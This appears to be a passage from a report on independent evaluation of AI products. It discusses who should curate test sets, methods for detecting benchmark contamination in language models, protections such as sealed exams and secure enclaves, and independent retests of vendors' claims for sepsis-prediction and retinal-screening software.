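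A regulator could do something similar for AI products by assigning each one to a testing body and paying that body a fixed fee from a pool. Checking the body's work would be harder than checking a pollution reading. A second laboratory could expose an invented score by rerunning the software on the same scans, but it would need scans from other patients to detect a biased choice of scans. If each set contained 100 cancers and the software found about 90% of them, the two results would have to differ by about 8.5 percentage points before anyone could rule out chance. The regulator would therefore miss a modest bias unless it combined results from many products.

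### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge investors for their ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

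While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, and it lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating.

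The comparison is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but it doesn't show that they got worse, because Moody's was already charging issuers and so isn't a neutral standard. A better test is whether the ratings predicted which companies failed to repay. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) ran this test and found that ratings from agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with ratings from agencies paid by investors. The suggested reason is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired, which would mean that some of the higher ratings were deserved.

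The agencies had better information, but according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), both S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government for inflating the ratings of mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis.

Charging the users of ratings does not fully remove conflicts of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' own preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from a company's other investors can counteract this. Similarly, a hospital group that has just signed a five-year contract for a scan reader may not want to pay for a test that could show the purchase was a mistake.

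The dispute over the 1970s ratings also suggests a way to judge curators. Just as a credit rating can be checked against later defaults, a medical AI's test score can be checked against what later happened to patients. If a vendor-funded curator gives higher scores than a public one, following up the patients could show which was right.

### Drug and device trials

In medicine, companies often pay for the trials of their own products. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 studies that compared industry-funded trials with others, and covered more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. In the 2012 version, industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome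 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). At that ratio, if half of other trials were positive, about two-thirds of industry-funded ones would be.

The industry-funded trials did not score worse on the usual measures of bias in trial methods. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* offers one possible explanation, which is that their conclusions went beyond their data. It also lists 11 studies of surgical research. Five found a link between funding and results, and six did not.

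*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that psychiatric drugs appeared substantially more effective when their own manufacturer paid for the trial. Because companies may fund trials of the products most likely to succeed, the study compared results for the same drugs when different sponsors had tested them against each other. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding, as ScienceBlog reported. Differences in dose, length and patients did not explain the gap. Publication bias, in which unfavourable results stay unpublished, was an important cause, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

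The same thing could easily happen with AI tests. Suppose two AI systems read scans equally well, and each has an even chance of winning on any one test set. A vendor that privately compares its system with the other on four independent sets has a 94% chance of winning at least once, and can publish only that result. Every test would be sound, so a regulator that examined only the published one would find nothing wrong. The curator can prevent this by registering each test before running it and publishing every result.

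Mixed funding may reduce the problem. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. But the difference may have other causes, because funding was not assigned at random and outside funders may choose riskier questions. Each trial also usually recruits new patients, whereas a biased test set can affect the scores of every product tested on it for years.

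### Choosing who builds a test

In a January 2025 memo, Thurnherr and colleagues offer a method for deciding who should develop a particular AI evaluation. They focus on the most advanced general models, especially the risk that one might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They describe four approaches: a government body develops the evaluation itself; a government body shares the work with hired experts; a public body, foundation or AI company funds a third party to do it; or the AI company does it itself.

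The memo refers to nine criteria but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

- the expertise the subject requires
- whether the work needs sensitive or classified information
- how urgently the evaluation is needed
- how strongly the developer's own incentives favour preventing the harm

The others concern the method:

- how much access to the AI model the developer needs
- the cost
- the technical skill required
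- how easily someone else can verify the finished evaluation

Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, access, clearance or money to do the work. They then ask which of the remaining candidates would be quickest and whether they are independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If a candidate is not independent, they ask whether a public body would notice that the evaluation didn't work, and how long that would take.

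For instance, they would have government bodies develop a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work could require classified information. For a test of whether a model helps people use unclassified biology, they suggest funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop evaluations that others can verify.

The test set for software that marks tumours in a screening programme, for example, needs patient records rather than classified information, and the law protects the two differently. The curator can run the finished software without seeing its code, so access to the model is a small obstacle. It is harder to get scans from several hospitals and establish which patients had cancer.

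| Who builds the test set | Capable? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Government body alone | Yes, if it runs the screening programme or can obtain the records | Independent, but may be slow to recruit radiologists |
| Government body with hired hospitals | Yes | Independent, with some effort spent on coordination |
| University group with a grant | Yes, if several hospitals take part | Independent if vendors do not control the grant |
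| Vendor | Yes, using scans it has already licensed | Probably fastest, but gains from an easy test |

The choice then depends on how easily someone could spot a bad test set. A public body can quickly see that a vendor has included too many large tumours, as long as the vendor records their sizes. It would have much more trouble detecting that the vendor had left out scans on which radiologists disagreed. The harm might show up only when patients returned with cancers the software had missed. For this product, the hired hospitals or the university group would be better choices than the vendor.

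The answer could differ for a narrower test. If the test checks whether the software can read files from a new scanner model, the vendor should probably build it, because the vendor knows the file formats and the hospital can check the result in an afternoon.

The framework does not weight its criteria, so two people could agree on every entry in the table and still choose different curators because one cares more about speed. Thurnherr and colleagues say it is not detailed enough to settle every case. The framework also concentrates on developing an evaluation, but a medical test set needs new cases for years afterwards. A university group with a three-year grant may therefore be the right body to build the test set but not to maintain it.

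### The price of independence

The main objection to independent curators is that they know less and work more slowly. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that the private sector has much of the necessary expertise and data. They add that public agencies tend to be cautious with money and slow to build skills in new fields. A curator that takes two years to assemble a test set may be testing products that vendors have already replaced.

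Independence also costs money, and the fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in financial accounting. The same probably applies to a curator learning how a hospital's records are organised, although a long relationship gives the curator and the hospital more time to become friendly.

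Vendors' data are harder to replace than their staff. A company's software running in 200 hospitals may encounter more cases of rare tumours in a month than a teaching hospital does in a year. The evidence on ratings suggests that a curator with no relationship to vendors might lose useful information. But a vendor can contribute data or money without choosing the curator or the cases. In Gujarat, auditors still took measurements inside the plants even though the plants no longer hired them.

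Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies negotiate with AI companies on behalf of outside evaluators, so that evaluators depend less on contracts with the companies they test. They also want funding to come from several sources, so that one budget cut does not end all testing. This is useful only if no funder gets special access to the test. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, led to a dispute about access.

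A vendor could donate scans that its own software reads well and its rivals' software reads badly, so the curator should draw a random sample from the vendor's records instead of accepting a selection. The vendor may also have trained its software on the scans it supplies. To avoid this problem when five vendors each supply a fifth of the test set, the curator can score each product only on the four-fifths that came from the others. Each product then gets a slightly different test, and the vendor that supplied the hardest cases gets the easiest one. The curator can correct for this by comparing any two products only on the three-fifths that neither vendor supplied, but with fewer cases the results are noisier.

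## Experiments that measure contamination

A curator can leave a vendor's scans out of that vendor's test only if the curator knows where the scans came from. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its system on, so they usually have to infer contamination from how the system behaves. Most experiments concern language models, which learn from enormous collections of web text that may include any test posted online. The drops in score that researchers have linked to contamination range from about one percentage point to nearly 40, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in their methods.

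### Looking for leaked cases

The most direct way to measure contamination is to search the training data for the test cases. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) gives a typical procedure for text. The program takes a 50-character stretch starting at each word of a question and calculates what share of these stretches appear in the training data. It classes the question as clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious otherwise.

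Few companies let outsiders search their training data for test questions, and the result of a search depends on how many consecutive words must match. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, cite a search for eight-word runs in Dolma, an open collection of training text, that found matches for 99.21% of the test questions in MedQA, a public set based on the US medical licensing exam. That figure probably overstates the leak, because many unrelated questions could begin with the eight words "A 45-year-old man presents to the emergency department". Longer runs cause fewer false alarms, but passages in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) that a model had not trained on still had an average 13-word overlap of 5.3% with its training data.

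Searches also miss leaks. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that they miss paraphrased questions and that these still raise scores. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) says they miss translations too.

A tester who cannot see a model's training data can look for contamination by altering the questions and checking whether the score falls. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models available in early 2025 scored between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points lower on the altered versions of those 68 than on the originals. This suggests that the models relied on familiar patterns, but not necessarily that they had seen the questions.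 The altered version is also harder, because the test-taker has to reject every other answer instead of recognising the right one. No doctors took both versions, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen. The method can also miss leaks, since a model that learned a medical fact from a leaked question may still answer the altered version correctly.

Testers can also compare a model's scores on older and newer questions. If its training data end in December 2023, they can't include a question first written in 2025, so a lower score on the newer questions may be a sign of contamination. But those questions may also be harder, or concern treatments the model has never encountered. *Test of Time* (2025) warns that the size of the fall can depend heavily on how the questions were made. One way to reduce these problems is to write new questions that match the old ones. *LLM Olympiad*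 (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a project that did so for school mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell by up to 13% in some families of models.

A tester can also hide part of a case and ask the model to supply it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) report in *From Small to Large* that when researchers hid one of the wrong answer choices in questions from MMLU, a public set covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 supplied its exact wording 57% of the time. That is strong evidence of a leak, because someone who knows a subject still can't know which wrong answers an examiner chose. A model's failure to supply the missing text proves much less. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, which similarly asked models to complete the second half of a question, notes that the absence of a match does not guarantee clean data. Seeing a question may also help a model little if it hasn't seen the answer,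 and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) points out that the questions in those exams are far more accessible than the answers.

Some tests assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to the words in text it was trained on. In *OLMo-Detect*, two such methods had average AUCs of 0.65 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. For text from the first stage of training, the figures were only 0.56 and 0.59. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes how testers can combine these weak signals over a whole test set and compare them with those from a reference set the model has not seen. The reference set has to resemble the test set closely, and a curator that has kept cases in reserve is well placed to provide one.

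| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Paraphrases and translations | Stock phrases |
| Rewording | Altered cases with checked answers | Leaked facts the system can apply to new wording | Alterations that make a case harder |
| Scores before and after a cutoff | Dated cases and a known cutoff | Old cases that reappear as new ones | Harder cases or new medical knowledge |
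| Recall of hidden text | Access to the system and sometimes its probabilities | Exposure that leaves no exact memory | Text that is easy to guess |

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied three of these methods to MMLU. In a sample of 513 questions, text overlap flagged 13.8%, while a recall test flagged an average of 72.5% across six models. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points on 100 questions when they were reworded to refer to things indirectly. The three methods identified the same categories of question as worst affected, so a curator could use them to decide which cases to replace first, but they are much less useful for estimating how much of a test has leaked. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls detection "a floor" because it can find contamination but can't rule it out.

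### Medical exams and fresh cases

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from three medical question sets, once with the multiple-choice options and once without. They then gave the models only the options and asked them to write the missing question. Another model judged whether the result matched the original.

The models reconstructed between 9% and 27% of the questions. On average, they correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest. Further checks suggested that contamination did not explain this gap. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that the models could have inferred 107 of them from the answer options and textbook knowledge. For example, options that list four drugs for the same disease reveal much of the question. Neither rater found a distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied.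 When the models were given the first half of 180 questions and had to finish them, they came close to the original wording in only 14 of 4,320 attempts.

Easy questions are easier to answer and to reconstruct. Even if every reconstruction came from a leak, removing the reconstructed questions would lower the average score only from 82.3% to 81.0%. The effect of contamination could be larger, because a model may have seen questions it can't reconstruct. But removing the answer options cut the average to 50.9%. A model helping with a real patient won't have four answers to choose from, so for a hospital assessing a model, the format of these exams is probably a bigger problem than contamination.

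Results on less exposed questions also suggest that the best models can pass exams without leaked answers. Cirkel and colleagues tested models on 7,485 questions supplied by the institute that sets Germany's state medical exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.3% correctly in the first exam and 98.4% in the second. Access to the official set is restricted, but earlier researchers obtained questions from these exams through educational platforms, so some may have leaked.

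Weaker models may benefit more from contamination. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimated that about a quarter of its questions had leaked to MedGemma-27B, a medical model. On 200 clean questions, that model and a few others chose the right answer noticeably less often, but scores for the quality of their reasoning barely changed.

In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested models on new clinical cases instead of exams. Every week their software collects cases from online medical communities where verified doctors have given advice, and turns that advice into marking criteria. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases published after their training cutoff than on the whole set of 2,756 cases. The largest fall was 3.99%.

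Some of this may reflect old knowledge instead of contamination. Yan and colleagues therefore gave six models access to medical references while they worked on cases from January 2026:

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

All six models scored higher with references, which suggests that missing knowledge explains part of the fall in scores. But the experiment didn't test whether references would also have raised scores on the older cases, so it can't separate the effect of missing knowledge from that of contamination.

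Few medical curators guard against contamination. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) assessed 56 medical tests of language models against 46 criteria for their MedCheck review, *Beyond the Leaderboard*, and found that 49 failed to address contamination. A language model proposed the scores and three researchers corrected them. Simple precautions include using only cases from after a certain date and adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can use to filter a test out of their training data. The reviewers relied on public documents, so a curator that took precautions without mentioning them would have scored badly, but a buyer couldn't have known about those precautions either.

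### Maps of streets already seen

In transport, the clearest example is online mapping, in which software uses a car's sensors to map the surrounding road as the car drives. Researchers mostly train and test this software on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of recorded drives. Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that the training and test recordings came from many of the same places. Software could therefore score well by recognising a street and reproducing its map from memory.

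The collections' creators had divided the recordings into training and test sets for a different task, detecting moving objects such as cars and pedestrians. Overlap between training and test samples matters less for that task because traffic changes between recordings, while lanes and crossings stay where they are. Lilja and colleagues divided the area into 60-metre squares. Argoverse 2 had nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes but covered only 1.7 times as many squares, so much of the extra data came from places already recorded. The overlap was larger in nuScenes.

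Assigning drives at random can easily put the same junction in both the training and test sets. Suppose five drives pass through a junction, and the curator independently assigns each drive to training with a probability of 70%. If one of the five lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%.

Lilja and colleagues proposed dividing the data by location, so that no test street appears in training. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), scores fell significantly under the new division, and some earlier conclusions about which software designs worked best may also have been misleading. A carmaker that trusted the old scores could have chosen the wrong design and expected too much of it.

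Advice to curators has since broadened. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* covers separating training and test data by place, time and features of the data, and describes an automatic check for near-duplicate images. The check reduces each image to a short code, with similar images getting similar codes, then compares the codes across the two sets. Other researchers tried this on two driving datasets, KITTI and Cirrus. The check should catch consecutive video frames split between the two sets. It could easily miss a junction filmed once at noon and once at night from the other direction, so a curator of mapping tests also needs to compare locations.

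### Forecasts of a known past

Financial firms often judge a forecasting system with a back-test, which runs it on past data and calculates how much money it would have made. A back-test is valid only if the system uses no information from after the date of each forecast. The text used to train a language model up to December 2023 may include what happened to a company's shares in 2021. Researchers call the resulting error look-ahead bias.

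*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured this bias in Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023. In one part of the experiment, the model read news headlines and forecast the next day's share returns. Separate queries left out the headline and measured how strongly the model recalled what had happened to the same company at that time. The analysis treats each forecast as

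forecast = what the headline justifies + γL

where L is the strength of the model's recall and γ is how much that recall affects its forecasts. Ordinary measures of accuracy can't distinguish the two parts. But if recall is helping, forecasts should be more accurate where L is higher, and this link should disappear for events after the cutoff.

The results followed that pattern. Measured recall fell sharply after December 2023, and in the 2024 data its link with forecast accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that memorisation accounts for a non-trivial share of these forecasts' apparent skill.

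Even a little memorisation can make a poor strategy look profitable. Suppose a model can predict whether a share will rise or fall with 51% accuracy, but has memorised the outcomes for 10% of the test days. It will be right 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 51% = 55.9% of the time in the back-test, but its advantage over a coin toss will shrink from 5.9 percentage points to 1 when the firm starts trading.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study in which language models recalled roughly when economic figures were released, but were sometimes off by several days. In a back-test, such an error could let a model use an inflation figure before it was published.

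*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) describes two checks that a curator could copy. One compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 in the period after the older model's training cutoff, when only the newer one could have memorised the outcomes. The other builds a portfolio purely from past currency returns the model has memorised. If the forecasting strategy does no better than this portfolio, there is no evidence of skill beyond memorisation.

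The cleanest remedy is to test only on events after the model's training cutoff, but this leaves little data. A year has about 250 trading days, so the standard error of a daily success rate near 50% is about 3.2 percentage points, far too large to tell 51% from 50%. Adding more companies helps less than it seems to, because shares tend to move together. Each new model with a later cutoff also shortens the clean period. Hiding the test set doesn't help, because the prices were already public. A bank's own payment records carry much less risk of contamination. Synthetic data, such as the dataset from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, also avoid the problem because the events in them never happened.

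### Ways to protect a test set

A sequestered test set works well if the vendor hands over its software, as developers do for NIST's face recognition tests. Companies with large language models usually keep them on their own servers, so the curator has to send the questions there. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that this reveals the questions to the model's owner in plain text. The owner can promise not to keep the questions, but the curator has to trust that promise.

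A rolling test set limits the damage from contamination by replacing cases regularly. LiveMedBench does this every week, and *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical test that a curator can regenerate when needed. New cases don't protect against a system that can search the web during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination. LiveMedBench would be vulnerable to this because the doctors' advice it collects is already online. The curator would have to block internet access or check what the system looked up.

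Frequent renewal also makes it harder to maintain a test's quality. LiveMedBench automates the renewal, and two doctors who checked 50 of its cases approved nearly all of them. But the automatic marks had a correlation of only 0.54 with the doctors' own, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was twice the correlation for a simpler automatic method, but it is still low for a test that a hospital might use to choose which product to buy.

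Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam that takes place once and then becomes public.

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the format of the answers, the time limits and the scoring policy.
2. They collect problems in confidence and bar the people who wrote them from entering.
3. They lock the problems in an encrypted file and publish its hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
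4. Competitors submit a final version of their system before seeing any problems.
5. The organisers run every system under the same conditions.
6. They publish the results, followed by the problems and the scoring software.

Competitors can't tune their systems to the problems or enter 20 versions and report only the best, and outsiders can check the organisers' work afterwards. Cruz and Aji would even keep the types of task secret, because they want to test general ability. A medical curator wouldn't need to do that, since the maker of a tumour detector already knows it will be tested on tumours. The larger obstacle in medicine is letting outsiders check the work, because privacy law or the terms of patients' consent may forbid the curator to publish the scans.

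*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A language model turns a question into long lists of numbers and needs only some of them to start its answer, whereas training requires the words themselves. The curator would run each question through a reference model and publish the numbers needed for answering, with the correct answers in plain text.

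The method works only if turning the numbers back into words is too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile, a model gives about the same answers as it would to the original questions, and testers can translate the numbers for other models. The translation is a likely weak point, because an error there could look like a mistake by the model under test. The method also relies on how language models generate text, so it wouldn't transfer easily to most systems that read scans or detect fraud.

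### Hiding both the model and the test

Double-blind evaluation hides the test from the vendor and the inside of the model from the curator. Trask and colleagues do this with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.

1. The vendor or the curator rents the enclave and starts it.
2. The enclave produces a signed code that identifies the software it is running. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed to.
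3. The vendor uploads its model and the curator uploads the test, each over an encrypted connection.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, which may have secret parts blacked out. An automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they have agreed on.

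Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, using unused safety questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. A second trial used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and the main burden was legal agreements and code review. MedPerf, a medical testing platform, has run encrypted imaging models in a similar enclave.

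The trial showed that a large company will accept such a test, but the protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect all of it, and Google's own services verified the enclave's signed code. Google also owned the model under test, so the usual argument for enclaves, that the cloud company has no reason to help anyone cheat, did not apply. Half of the paper's authors work for Google. A stronger trial would use another company's cloud and an independent check of the software.

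### Who checks the curator?

All of these methods keep at least some cases secret for a time, which makes the curator's mistakes harder to find. In the medical exam experiment, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions, counting those from a fourth question set about research abstracts. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer that the answer key marked wrong. An AI auditor judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 of the 107. Nananukul and Kejriwal could look for such errors because the questions were public.

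These errors hardly affected the ranking. Removing all 125 questions that the auditor flagged, including some that only certain models had missed, raised every model's accuracy by two or three points, and only two models swapped places. A buyer comparing products would have seen almost the same ranking, but a regulator with a pass mark of 90% might have rejected a product that should have passed. Faulty answers can also hide real differences between models. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected set of mathematics problems on which one model made eight times as many errors as another, although the two had made the same number on the original set.

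*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should normally publish every case, the system's response and its score. To show that this is practical, it introduces OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 test items. Such data can reveal items on which strong models do worse than weak ones, which may mean the official answer is wrong.

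Patterns across test items can reveal faults that a total score would not show. In one test of simple deduction, models had to say which animal another animal was afraid of. When researchers grouped 1,000 of the items by how models performed on them, the groups largely matched the correct answers: sheep in one, wolf in another, and mouse and cat in the third. The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name.

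One objection to publishing test cases is that it contaminates them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter out cases they know about, and that outsiders can investigate suspected leaks more easily. Filtering works only if developers want to do it, and a vendor with a product to sell may not. The paper also accepts delayed release, access for approved users and withholding some cases, which brings its position closer to that of people who favor secrecy.

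*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls for secret questions but objects to private tests in which the curator alone controls access, updates and scoring. Its proposed system, PeerBench, retires a fixed share of questions in every round and can then release them. The people who check the test would publish hashes of the questions and answers beforehand, so that nobody could secretly correct a mistake. Errors would still affect products tested before the release, and the curator would need a way to correct those results.

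If patient privacy rules out any public release of the scans and labels, a curator could let an independent panel inspect them under the same confidentiality rules as its own staff. The curator could also publish how many products got each case right. Results for individual products should wait until the cases are no longer used for testing, because a vendor that learns its answer to a yes/no case was wrong can infer the right one.

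### What each remedy demands

| Remedy | What the curator has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Guard the cases, run the systems and arrange an outside check of the labels | One leak can spoil the whole set |
| Rolling set | Find and label new cases continually, and keep scores comparable | Hurried labelling, or answers already online |
| Sealed exam | Prepare a new set for every exam, run all entries together and secure the right to publish | Mistakes come to light only after the results |
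| Contamination-resistant format | Encode the questions and help testers translate them for other models | Poor translation, or someone recovering the text |
| Double-blind evaluation | Review code, negotiate contracts and verify the enclave | Code that nobody can inspect, or errors in the hidden test |

The cost of labelling may decide which of these methods a medical curator can afford. If three radiologists read every scan, each new sealed exam of 1,000 scans needs 3,000 readings. A rolling set of the same size that replaces a fifth of its scans each year needs 600 new readings a year. Double-blind evaluation needs no extra readings, so it could suit a curator whose cases are expensive to replace, provided the curator can hire people who know how to check an enclave.

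## Vendors' own results against independent tests

A test set with no leaks can still overstate a product's performance if the vendor chose the cases. To measure this effect, someone else has to run the product on cases the vendor didn't choose. The best evidence comes from medicine, where a hospital that has bought the software already holds the patient records it needs to test it. One widely used product did far worse than its maker had reported, while its successor did about as well as reported, so buyers can't apply a standard correction to every vendor's figures.

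### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an often fatal reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, also offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the first version by 2021, when a team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised an alert for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct.

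Epic used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate the model, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the Michigan team disagreed mainly about the reference standard. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so if a doctor orders them at noon and the patient's score jumps at 12:15, the jump may only reflect the doctor's own suspicion. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

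Epic replied that doctors and nurses should use a higher alert threshold, which would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also catch fewer patients with sepsis, and it would not change the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. External tests of the first version of Epic's model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

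Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and the independent figures ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model is clearly better, but Epic and the independent testers also now define sepsis the same way. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the second version on a consensus definition called Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues scored it against the same definition.

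On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable in those circumstances. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30.1% at Michigan. They then set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% (0.60 × 69.9%) of Michigan's sepsis cases in advance.

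### Retinal photographs

Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to find retinal damage, called diabetic retinopathy, before they lose their sight. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of companies' screening software on eye photographs from US military veterans. The researchers invited 23 companies, and five took part, submitting seven algorithms. Each company sent locked software on a workstation, which the researchers ran offline and wiped afterwards. The test used 311,604 images from 23,724 patients in Seattle and Atlanta, and none of the participating companies had used any of these images in development.

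Measured against the veterans' health service's graders, sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the software correctly passes, ranged from 60.4% to 83.7%. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes these results as worse than the vendors' in-house ones. But nobody outside the study can calculate the gap for any product, because Lee and colleagues had agreed not to reveal which algorithm belonged to which company.

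Some of the gap probably came from the test's referral rules. The veterans' service refers patients with any retinopathy, while many health systems refer only moderate or worse cases. It also refers patients whose photographs are unreadable. Staff in Seattle did not routinely dilate patients' pupils, and graders there could not read the photographs from 16.2% of visits, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta. By the study's counts, visits with unreadable photographs made up more than half of the Seattle visits that needed referral. An algorithm that tried to grade blurred photographs could therefore score much lower on sensitivity without missing any visible disease.

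More seriously, one algorithm missed 11 of the 43 most advanced cases of retinopathy (25.6%) in a sample of 735 visits that specialists regraded. The service's graders caught every readable case in the sample that was moderate or worse. With so few advanced cases, the algorithm's true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 40%, but even 15% would be alarming in software that decides who sees an eye doctor. All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere.

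A larger English comparison, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), named the products. It covered eight products from 25 invited companies and used about 200,000 consecutive screening visits in north-east London. Sensitivity for disease needing referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and every product found at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases. These figures are higher than the American ones partly because England doesn't refer patients for mild retinopathy alone and its screeners routinely dilate pupils.

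When results name the products, a buyer can compare each product's sensitivity with the share of visits it flags. NEC's software found 98.7% of the patients needing referral but flagged 73.5% of all visits, so human graders would still have most of their work to do. MONA's software flagged only 22.8% of visits and found 84.2% of the patients needing referral, just short of the standard England sets for its human graders.

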